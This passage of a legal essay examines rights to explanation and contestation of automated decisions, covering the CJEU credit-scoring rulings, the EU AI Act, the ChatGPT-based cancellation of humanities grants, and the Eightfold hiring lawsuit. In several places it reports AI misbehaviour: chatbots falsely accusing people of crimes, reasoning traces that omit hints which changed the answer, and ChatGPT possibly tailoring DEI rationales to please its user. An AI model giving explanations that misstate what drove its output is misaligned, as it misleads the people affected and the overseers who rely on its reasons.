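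### Why a private chatbot company does not owe these duties

In *Mathews*, Powell describes procedural due process as a limit on "governmental decisions". The job applicant whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud is dealing with a private AI company and a private employer, so the Constitution doesn't require either to give her notice or a hearing. Applying to a public school would not help her much, because she has no contract yet and so probably no property interest in the job. Even a false accusation by a public official might not entitle her to due process, because, as Citron notes, the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Davis* that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process rights.

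Constitutional limits apply when officials use a private company's model to make their own decisions, as they did with ChatGPT in the cancelled humanities grants case. SAS was also a private company, but the school district was the one that owed a duty to the teachers.

Legislators could place similar duties on companies. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that safeguards for automated scoring should draw on the due process tradition, and that regulators should be able to test the systems and individuals should be able to challenge the results. A chatbot company could object that, unlike a school district, it usually doesn't know that anyone has acted on its answer. That is a fair objection to requiring a hearing before every answer, but not to requiring the company to save the input and run it again once someone complains.

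## The right to an explanation in Europe: the Austrian credit-score case

Unlike American constitutional duties, Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to private companies as well as governments. On 27 February 2025 the EU's highest court applied it to the case of a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she could require the credit-scoring company whose assessment led to the refusal to explain how it had used her data.

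### A good score and a refusal

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a phone operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which found that a woman identified only as CK was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

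The company had told CK only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 an Austrian court decided that this was not enough. The decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that the company had already complied. CK challenged the council before Vienna's Administrative Court.

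That court noticed that the explanation did not match the outcome. The score Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as a bad risk for a contract at €10 a month. The explanation she received seemed to be for a different score from the one that led to the refusal.

An expert advised the Vienna court that the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. CK could then have recalculated her own score and seen whether the rule fitted other people's, which is more than the Houston teachers could do. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of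 Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to this information.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

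Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused CK a contract, and a scoring company can argue that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument in the case that became the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA about her data. It sent her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

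The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the bank, which would have that duty, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

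### The procedure "actually applied"

Before CK's case, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, but not in Article 22. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that people were entitled only to general information about how a system works, not the reasons for a particular decision. Selbst and Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if it enables a person to use her other rights.

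The Court of Justice of the EU took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It reasoned that CK could not effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the specific result.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Most people could do nothing with the formula, and she would have to find the important parts of the description herself. The complexity of the system does not justify giving no explanation.

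The explanation must at least let her understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", a phrase missing from the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment. The release is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the ruling better, because a list of data alone would not describe a procedure.

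The words "actually applied" matter most for the mismatch in CK's case, and they in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet did not give her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she has a right to see that profile. If it calculated two different results, it has to explain how it reached the one that was used.

CK cannot easily tell whether the company has met that requirement. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check that the decision was really based on what the company told her. The Court of Justice required a true explanation but did not adopt the expert's list, and it noted that companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. She can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15, but she may have to rely on a regulator or court to check the calculation.

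### Explaining a decision by changing the data

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a company uses this invented rule and rejects anyone who scores below 60:

score = 40 + 5 × years at current address + 0.5 × age − 30 × unpaid debts on file

A 34-year-old woman who has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid debt on file scores 40 + 10 + 17 − 30 = 37. The company could tell her that without the debt she would have scored 67 and passed. If she has never had an unpaid debt, she then knows what to dispute without needing to understand the formula.

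But the company could also tell her that she would have passed, with a score of 62, if she had lived at her address for seven years. That explanation is equally true but gives her nothing to dispute. A company that wants fewer complaints has some reason to prefer it, and the judgment doesn't specify which changes a company must report. A court applying the judgment should probably require the explanation to cover entries that could be wrong, such as debts, rather than facts nobody disputes.

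### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow a rule that decides the matter in advance. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can limit what the company discloses, but it cannot let the company refuse to tell the person anything.

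In Houston, by contrast, the judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the software company's secrets protected. The European procedure is better for someone who wants to know what happened in her own case. It would also suit some disputes over hidden reasoning traces, since an AI company that owed someone an explanation could not refuse merely because rivals might copy its model.

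Confidential inspection works better for a formula than for facts about a person. A regulator can check the arithmetic, but only CK would know if her file listed an address where she had never lived. She therefore needs to see her own data even if the formula stays secret. The procedure can also be very slow. More than five years passed between the final Austrian decision in her favour and the EU Court of Justice's ruling, which left a Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

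### What people say they need

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people for about an hour each about what would help them contest an automated accusation. All had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. The researchers chose equal numbers with low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

The scenario was based on a system Amsterdam had designed to estimate which reports of illegal holiday rentals were likely to be correct. The city had not put it into use by January 2024. Each participant read an invented letter from the city where they rented out a home. The letter warned that they had broken the rules, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then received an information sheet that listed the factors behind the system's result and their weights,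 such as +3.87 for the street code, +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous and +0.63 for the floor area.

Every participant first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which they could not learn from the list of weights. One wanted to know whether the city was accusing them of an offence or reporting a probability, and said, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants were looking for the rule they had supposedly broken and the evidence for it. Someone with a licence could simply produce it, but someone who had never rented out the home would have more trouble proving that. Some participants began to question the system itself only in this second situation.

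Participants' interest in how the system worked depended on what they could do with the information. Most of those who knew little about AI did not want to know how it worked. Those with medium knowledge asked about the data, partly to look for bias. Participants who had worked on AI fairness also wanted to examine the model and how the city had developed it.

Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought a group could more feasibly challenge the system itself, since it could look for a pattern in the errors. Many resented having to prove their innocence, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that city employees contest the system's results before sending any letters. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) also considers expert help, and describes an interface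 that the researchers built with social counsellors to help the counsellors contest a welfare fraud system's results.

These interviews support the Court's view that a formula is not an explanation, but they also suggest a limit to explaining a result by showing how different data would change it. If the city told a homeowner that the system would not have flagged her on a different street, she still would not know whether anyone had evidence that she rented out her home. A credit score predicts the future, so there may be no such evidence to ask for, and how different data would change the score may be the most useful thing a company can provide.

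The study has limits. All the participants had a university degree, and 16 of the 21 rented out homes in the Netherlands or Spain. They responded to an imaginary accusation. A few said they would have skipped the information sheet if the interview had not required it, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. Yurrita and colleagues did not test whether any of this information would help people overturn a false accusation.

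### Would a language model's reasoning meet the standard?

Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application and rejects people without human review. Each rejection is an automated decision, so an applicant can ask the lender to explain the procedure it actually applied to her.

The raw reasoning trace would probably not be enough. A long trace resembles the step-by-step account that the Court rejected as neither concise nor intelligible. It may also not show what was actually applied, since traces in the experiments with planted hints often omitted a hint that had changed the answer.

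The applicant might still be able to get parts of the trace through her right to a copy of her personal data under Article 15. The Court indicated in CK's case that this right covers data a company generates itself, such as a credit profile, and sentences about the applicant in a stored trace seem to fit that description. She could then use them as evidence, even though they would not satisfy the lender's duty to explain.

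A summary of the trace is easier to read than the trace itself, but it cannot restore what the trace left out. If the lender sent the summary as its whole explanation, it would be vouching for text it could not check against the decision.

A list of sources would show which documents the model had received about her, which is part of what the Court requires. If somebody else's bankruptcy notice were among them, she would quickly spot it. But the list would not show which documents affected the result, or how.

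A better explanation would combine the lender's instructions to the model, the data the lender supplied and the results of changing those data. Since a model's answers vary, the lender would need to run each version many times. Testing 30 facts separately, with 100 runs for each, takes 3,000 runs. Separate tests can also miss a false debt that appears in two entries, because removing either one may change nothing while the other remains. Testing all 435 pairs would catch this but take 43,500 runs. The lender could greatly reduce the work by testing only the entries that the applicant disputes, alone and together.

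One could object that even this describes how the model behaves rather than the principles it applied. Perhaps nobody can state those principles, but the Court said that complexity does not remove the duty to explain. On a strict reading, a lender may not let a model make decisions that the lender cannot explain. I think a more lenient reading is better supported, because the Court accepted explanations of how different data would have changed the result, and producing those has never required anyone to look inside a model. But the tests would have to use the version of the model that rejected her, and the lender would have to report the results honestly.

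Scholars disagree about how much such explanations help. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, treats an explanation of the decision and the process as the basis for contesting the decision meaningfully. But in Stewart's collection of court cases, people with access to evidence usually won whether or not they had received a good explanation. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), by Lyons and colleagues, finds that responses to an Australian consultation on AI emphasised enforceable rights, redress and human review as protection against a more powerful decision-maker. Testing how changed data would affect the result narrows this disagreement somewhat, because a test that the applicant can request and others can repeat is evidence as well as explanation.

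### Is a chatbot's false statement a decision?

The job applicant whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud has a harder case than the lender's customer. It was the employer who rejected her, so Article 22 appeared not to cover the chatbot's role. The SCHUFA judgment weakens this objection. If the employer drew strongly on the chatbot's answer, she could argue that producing the answer was itself the decision.

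The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating someone's reliability or behaviour. The gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA's case also exists here, because the employer cannot explain why the chatbot linked her to a crime, and the chatbot company can reply that it made no hiring decision.

However, a general chatbot differs substantially from SCHUFA, which produced scores for businesses to use in deciding whom to contract with. Low scores nearly always led banks to refuse. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, usually without its maker knowing what the user will do next. An employer who considers one chatbot answer alongside a CV and an interview is also in a different position from those banks. The applicant would need evidence of how much weight the employer gave the answer, and only the employer has that evidence.

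Treating the answer as a decision would also mean that Article 22 prohibited it, even if it were true, unless a law specifically authorised it. The chatbot company has no contract with her and she has not consented, so the article's other two exceptions would not apply. Courts will probably hesitate to extend the prohibition to every chatbot answer that someone might rely on.

The argument is much stronger if an employer runs every applicant's name through a chatbot and automatically rejects anyone it links to a crime. The employer, at least, is then making an automated decision, and the chatbot's answer plays the same determining role as SCHUFA's scores. By contrast, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and nobody is known to have acted on the answer. It is hard to identify a decision in his case, though a false accusation of murder could affect him significantly if it spread.

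People whose cases fall outside Article 22 lose the right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision. They still have the ordinary rights to get a copy of their data and to have false data corrected, and Holmen's complaint is based on the right to correction.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits the job applicant's situation more closely because it does not require a decision to be fully automated. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

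| | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rely on most kinds of listed high-risk system, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| If a human made the final decision | Only if the human drew strongly on the automated result | Yes |
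| Who must explain | The company responsible for the decision, which can be the scoring company | The organisation that used the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

The applicant would ask the employer, not the chatbot company. The employer might be able to describe the chatbot's role quite well, for example by telling her that it searched her name in the chatbot and rejected her because of the answer. She would then learn that the accusation exists. But the Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, and a general chatbot is not necessarily intended for hiring. An employer who adopts one to screen applicants may bring it into the high-risk category, but it is less certain that asking a single question about one applicant would do so.

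The EU has since delayed much of this. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services, 16 months later than planned. The amendments also provide a grace period for the duty to tell people that an organisation is using such a system on them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Without that notice, many people will not know to ask for an explanation.

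It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk rules. One could argue that Article 86 has applied since the original date, 2 August 2026. An employer could reply that it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules take effect.

The GDPR has not changed yet, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate set of amendments that would rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop this change. The Council revised its text again in May, so the early draft may differ from the position the Council adopted on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital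 rulebook*, 2026).

The Commission has also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts interpret this, it could affect someone who wants a chatbot's records for a defamation suit. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a news page on netzpolitik.org, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposals would weaken employees' data rights. It notes that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their rights at work.

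Parliament is due to agree on its own position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and negotiations with the Council will follow. Until those negotiations finish, CK and people in her situation can rely on Articles 15 and 22 as the Court of Justice interpreted them.

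## ChatGPT's written reasons in court: the cancelled humanities grants

Over three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 American scholars received notices cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the President's executive office, had asked ChatGPT about most of the projects and saved its written reasons. Unlike CK, who knew that a company had scored her, the scholars did not know that anyone had asked a chatbot about their work. On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, declared the cancellations unlawful and used many of ChatGPT's reasons as evidence.

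### One question about 1,162 grants

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and other targeted subjects. In March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or reviewed humanities projects.

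Fox used ChatGPT on the 1,162 grants that NEH staff had rated N/A. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) gives the full prompt. For each grant, Fox submitted the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to "respond factually in less than 120 characters", to begin with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation, and not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". He didn't define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

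This prompt made a "Yes" fairly easy to get, since much work on history or culture relates in some way to diversity. The limit of 120 characters, or about 20 words, left room for a verdict and one reason but not for doubts. An explanation written after "Yes" cannot have led to that answer. A reasoning trace written beforehand could have, but neither the opinion nor the plaintiffs' statement mentions one or identifies the version of ChatGPT.

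Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings. The combined list labeled 1,057 grants as DEI. If NEH staff had flagged a grant, the rationale column recorded only that fact. Otherwise it contained ChatGPT's explanation, word for word.

About 400 other grants had no DEI label from either NEH staff or ChatGPT. If all of these were among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered no about a third of the time. DOGE presumed that Biden-era grants were wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities, so it cancelled most of these too, and only about 40 grants survived.

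### What the grantees were told

The notice of 1 April 2025 told each grantee that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting money to support the President's agenda. It cited an executive order that, as the American Council of Learned Societies points out, did not mention NEH. Neither DEI nor ChatGPT appeared in the notice. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, but DOGE staff wrote them and Fox added the signature.

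ChatGPT's answers were claims about people's projects more than about the people, since a book can relate to DEI without reflecting badly on its author. The notice did make a claim about the grantees, by implying that they had broken their agreements. McMahon found that DOGE had not examined whether any of them had. A scholar might have disproved this with a progress report, but the notice did not explain how to object. It gave McDonald's email address for "only urgent questions".

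Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual grantees sued in May 2025. The government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them revealed that DOGE had used ChatGPT. In December the judge ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, and Fox, Cavanaugh and two NEH officials testified in January 2026.

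According to the American Historical Association's *NEH Discovery Documents & Deposition Videos*, the plaintiffs filed the evidence with their motion for judgment on 6 March 2026, and The New York Times reported on it the next day. The notices had gone out 11 months earlier. Even McDonald, whose name was on them, testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used.

### Four projects and ChatGPT's reasons

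The table shows four projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason | What a reader can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how plastics companies got cities to change their building and waste codes | It "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials" | The reason has no apparent connection with DEI |
| A way to digitise old medical books with paper flaps so that the flaps still work | It promotes "inclusivity in digitization efforts" | The project is about a technical problem |
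| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" | The reason is true, but it may not be a lawful ground for cancelling a grant |
| Public discussions about Chinese American veterans | It recognises their "contributions and experiences" | ChatGPT answered no for a project involving veterans in West Texas |

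Anyone who reads the project descriptions can see what is wrong with the first two reasons. McDonald testified that the one about the medical books mischaracterised the grant. In some cases, a single word may have determined ChatGPT's answer. A whaling museum promised visitors an "inclusive" experience in its description, and ChatGPT cited this as a reason for answering yes. The answer might have been different if the museum had written "welcoming" instead.

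The makers of the Colfax documentary had no factual error to correct. Their best argument was that the government may not cancel a grant because the project is about Black history. ChatGPT's reason helped them because it was some evidence that DOGE had flagged the documentary for its subject.

The organisers of the Chinese American discussions could not have found the inconsistency without also seeing the answer about West Texas. The comparison is imperfect because that project was about reading war literature. A better test would have been to remove "Chinese American" from the description and repeat the question many times. McMahon doesn't mention anyone doing this.

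The plastics answer also makes it unclear how well the record preserves what Fox did. The answer is almost 180 characters long and uses the phrase "This description", breaking two of the prompt's rules. Either ChatGPT didn't follow those rules or Fox worded the prompt differently for that grant, and the answer doesn't show which.

### An objection from inside the agency

One person, McDonald, saw the reasons in time to object. On 1 April 2025, the day before Fox sent most of the notices, McDonald emailed him about the spreadsheet. He argued that DOGE had no justification for cancelling a project if the written rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. He described the projects that NEH staff had rated N/A as "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

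McDonald was in a far better position than any grantee to contest ChatGPT's reasons. He could read them, he had worked at NEH for more than twenty years, and by law he was in charge of its grants. Before anyone had lost money, he made much the same argument that the plastics historian would have made. It failed because Fox and Cavanaugh did not have to answer him and he did not overrule them.

A grantee who persuaded Fox that a project had nothing to do with DEI would probably still have lost the grant, because DOGE also cancelled most of the grants without a DEI label.

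### How the judge used the reasons

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority over the grants. She did not rely on procedural due process, the basis of the Houston teachers' successful claim.

The First Amendment prevents the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes someone's viewpoint. The government can choose what it says itself, but NEH grants pay for scholars to express their own ideas. The judge treated support for DEI as a viewpoint and ruled that DOGE had cancelled grants because it thought they expressed that viewpoint. The "DEI Rationale" column was part of her evidence. She also found that DOGE had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration, but ChatGPT's answers had little to do with that finding.

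The written reasons mattered more to the equal protection claim. When the government classifies by race, it must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. According to McMahon, the reasons for hundreds of grants made clear that ChatGPT had classified them as DEI solely because they involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Fox had defended some of these classifications under oath. When a lawyer asked him why the Colfax documentary was DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

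In deciding whether DOGE had authority to cancel the grants, the judge relied mainly on emails and testimony. Congress had given power over NEH's grants to the agency's chair, not DOGE, and the chair generally had to consider an expert council's recommendation before awarding one. The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, so his email acknowledging that it was DOGE's was especially damaging.

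The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected it, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

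Many of the DEI labels were plainly wrong, but the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that. When McMahon allowed the case to proceed as a class action, she reasoned that DOGE had acted on the label, and that this mattered whether or not the label was accurate. This helped the grantees because one ruling could cover all of them without arguments over a thousand project descriptions.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the notices and to inform every affected grantee of the ruling in writing. It did not order the government to pay the grants immediately, and grantees who want to enforce payment may need to sue in a different court. The American Historical Association's timeline ends on the day of the ruling, so it does not show whether the government appealed. It does list an August 2025 appeal by the association and two other plaintiffs over claims the judge dismissed earlier.

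### Reasons given at the time

American law already has rules about officials who supply reasons late or dishonestly. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The agency relied on earlier court decisions that did not support its order. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the agency had not given when it issued the order.

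Under this rule, a court judges an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. Reasons its lawyers add later don't count. But the rule doesn't guarantee a different result. The commission made the same decision again and gave new reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), an agency gave its reason on time, but it was not the real reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found his explanation contrived and did not let the decision stand.

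McMahon's opinion restates the *Chenery* rule, without citing the case, when it describes her December order about the missing documents. It cites *Department of Commerce* to explain why she needed a fuller record. Neither rule decided the case. Courts usually apply both under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging agency decisions, and McMahon did not decide the claims under that act because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them.

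A language model makes the timing part of the *Chenery* rule less useful. The rule is good at excluding reasons that lawyers think up after someone sues, but it would not exclude ChatGPT's reasons, because Fox had them on file before he sent the notices. An official can now generate a separate reason for each of a thousand decisions without considering any of them, and those reasons may have played no part in the decisions.

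A more useful question is whether the reason was genuine, which is what the Supreme Court asked in *Department of Commerce*. Evidence of what the official wanted from the model can help answer it. Fox testified that the review was meant to find more grants to put "on the road to termination", and that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. This sounds more like a search for justifications than an assessment. In the government's favour, the prompt allowed ChatGPT to answer no, and it apparently did so for hundreds of grants.

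### Whose reasons were they?

The written reasons are weak evidence of why ChatGPT answered yes. Experiments have shown that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers, and here ChatGPT gave its explanation after its answer. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons to satisfy what it inferred Fox wanted. That is hard to reconcile with her finding that it classified hundreds of grants solely because of race or another protected trait, because reasons made up to please Fox may not reveal what led to the classifications.

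ChatGPT's reasons were also less consistent than the plaintiffs suggested. The American Council of Learned Societies states that ChatGPT never classified a grant as DEI because it involved a majority group. But ChatGPT classified a grant to restore an old house in Albany, New York, as DEI because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period.

The Constitution restricts what officials do, so the ruling on equal protection does not depend on what happened inside the model. Fox testified that he agreed with ChatGPT about the Colfax documentary and a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. He explained that the film focused on Jewish cultures and women's voices within them. In these cases ChatGPT's reason also became an official's reason, whether or not it accurately described how the model reached its answer.

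The reason recorded for the plastics history may well not have been anyone's actual reason. Fox copied it into the spreadsheet, and nothing in the opinion suggests that he considered whether it made sense. The judge still attributed it to the government, which seems right, since an agency could otherwise avoid responsibility by reading as little as possible.

Holding the government responsible for a reason doesn't show that the reason explains the decision. McDonald testified that the aim was to get as close as possible to a "clean slate" by reviewing all the open grants from the Biden years. DOGE's treatment of the 400 grants without a DEI label supports his account. So the plastics grant would probably have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT wrote about it.

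### How much the written reasons added

The plaintiffs won a preliminary injunction in July 2025, mainly on First Amendment grounds, before they had the ChatGPT evidence. The government later accepted that NEH grants had ended because of their perceived relation to DEI. The First Amendment ruling would therefore probably have been the same without ChatGPT's reasons.

The additional evidence made a much bigger difference on authority. In July the judge did not think the plaintiffs had shown they were likely to win on this point, but in May she ruled for them. But the evidence that changed was mostly about who had made the decisions, such as McDonald's email and Cavanaugh's testimony that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation.

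ChatGPT's reasons contributed most to the equal protection claim, which the plaintiffs added only after obtaining the new evidence. Even for that claim, they also had evidence in Fox's own words. Before he first met NEH's leaders, he had searched grant descriptions for a list of terms he called "Detection Codes", including "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the list had no corresponding terms such as "white" or "heterosexual".

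ChatGPT's reasons linked this general approach to individual grants and gave the plaintiffs' lawyers something specific to ask Fox about. His answers were probably more valuable than the reasons themselves, because they removed most of the doubt about whether he agreed with ChatGPT's reasons.

The prompt was also better evidence than any single reason ChatGPT gave. An official wrote it, and it shows that he set a low bar for linking a grant to DEI and didn't define the term. Without the prompt, a reader might mistake a sentence about "inclusivity in digitization efforts" for the conclusion of someone who had studied the project.

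The written reasons survived because Fox had put them in spreadsheets that the government eventually handed over. DOGE staff had also used Signal, a messaging app, with some messages set to delete automatically. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the lost messages, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them.

National associations with lawyers needed about ten months of litigation to get this evidence and make it public. Several individual plaintiffs had grants of $60,000, and few people in their position could have afforded that litigation alone.

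## Seeing and disputing a file about oneself: the Eightfold lawsuit

The scholars who lost their humanities grants needed months of litigation to learn what ChatGPT had written about their projects. American job applicants can find out sooner what is in a background report that an employer buys on them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress strengthened in 1996, the employer must show them the report before rejecting them because of it, and they can dispute its contents. On 20 January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks applicants, arguing that the Act also covers the company's scores.

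### What the two applicants allege

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through a web address that included "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft in July 2025 for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview for any job she applied for through Eightfold's system. These allegations, still unproven, come from the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which the women's lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, filed in a California state court.

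The complaint alleges that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with the employer's records and with data from sites such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. It alleges only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs suspect but cannot yet show, that the company also gathered both women's social media profiles, location data and browsing activity. The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy as allowing for inferences about an applicant's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". The law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", while the complaint's written allegations refer more generally to predictions about personality.

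Employers receive a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. Drawing on a blog post by an Eightfold engineer, the complaint describes three stages:

1. A language model converts the job description and the résumé into lists of numbers, so that similar jobs with different titles come out close together.
2. The software adds features such as overlapping skills, seniority, likely future job titles and resemblance to people who have done the job well.
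3. Another model blends these into one prediction, using what it learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs.

Eightfold says the score measures how well a person fits a particular job and does not rate the person. The complaint alleges that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone reads their applications.

The applicants see none of this. Kistler told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by the National Law Review, that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues". Her lawyers have the same problem. The complaint doesn't give either woman's score or identify any false entry about them.

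That would be a serious weakness in a defamation suit, but this claim is about procedure. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold supplied reports without first making employers certify that they would follow the Act's rules on consent, notice and disputes. As the National Law Review points out, they don't have to prove that the score was wrong or biased. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, even without proof of financial loss.

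### Eightfold's answer

Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or that its customers provided. It moved the case to federal court on 2 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a training company. In April it asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the Act applies. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on 1 October.

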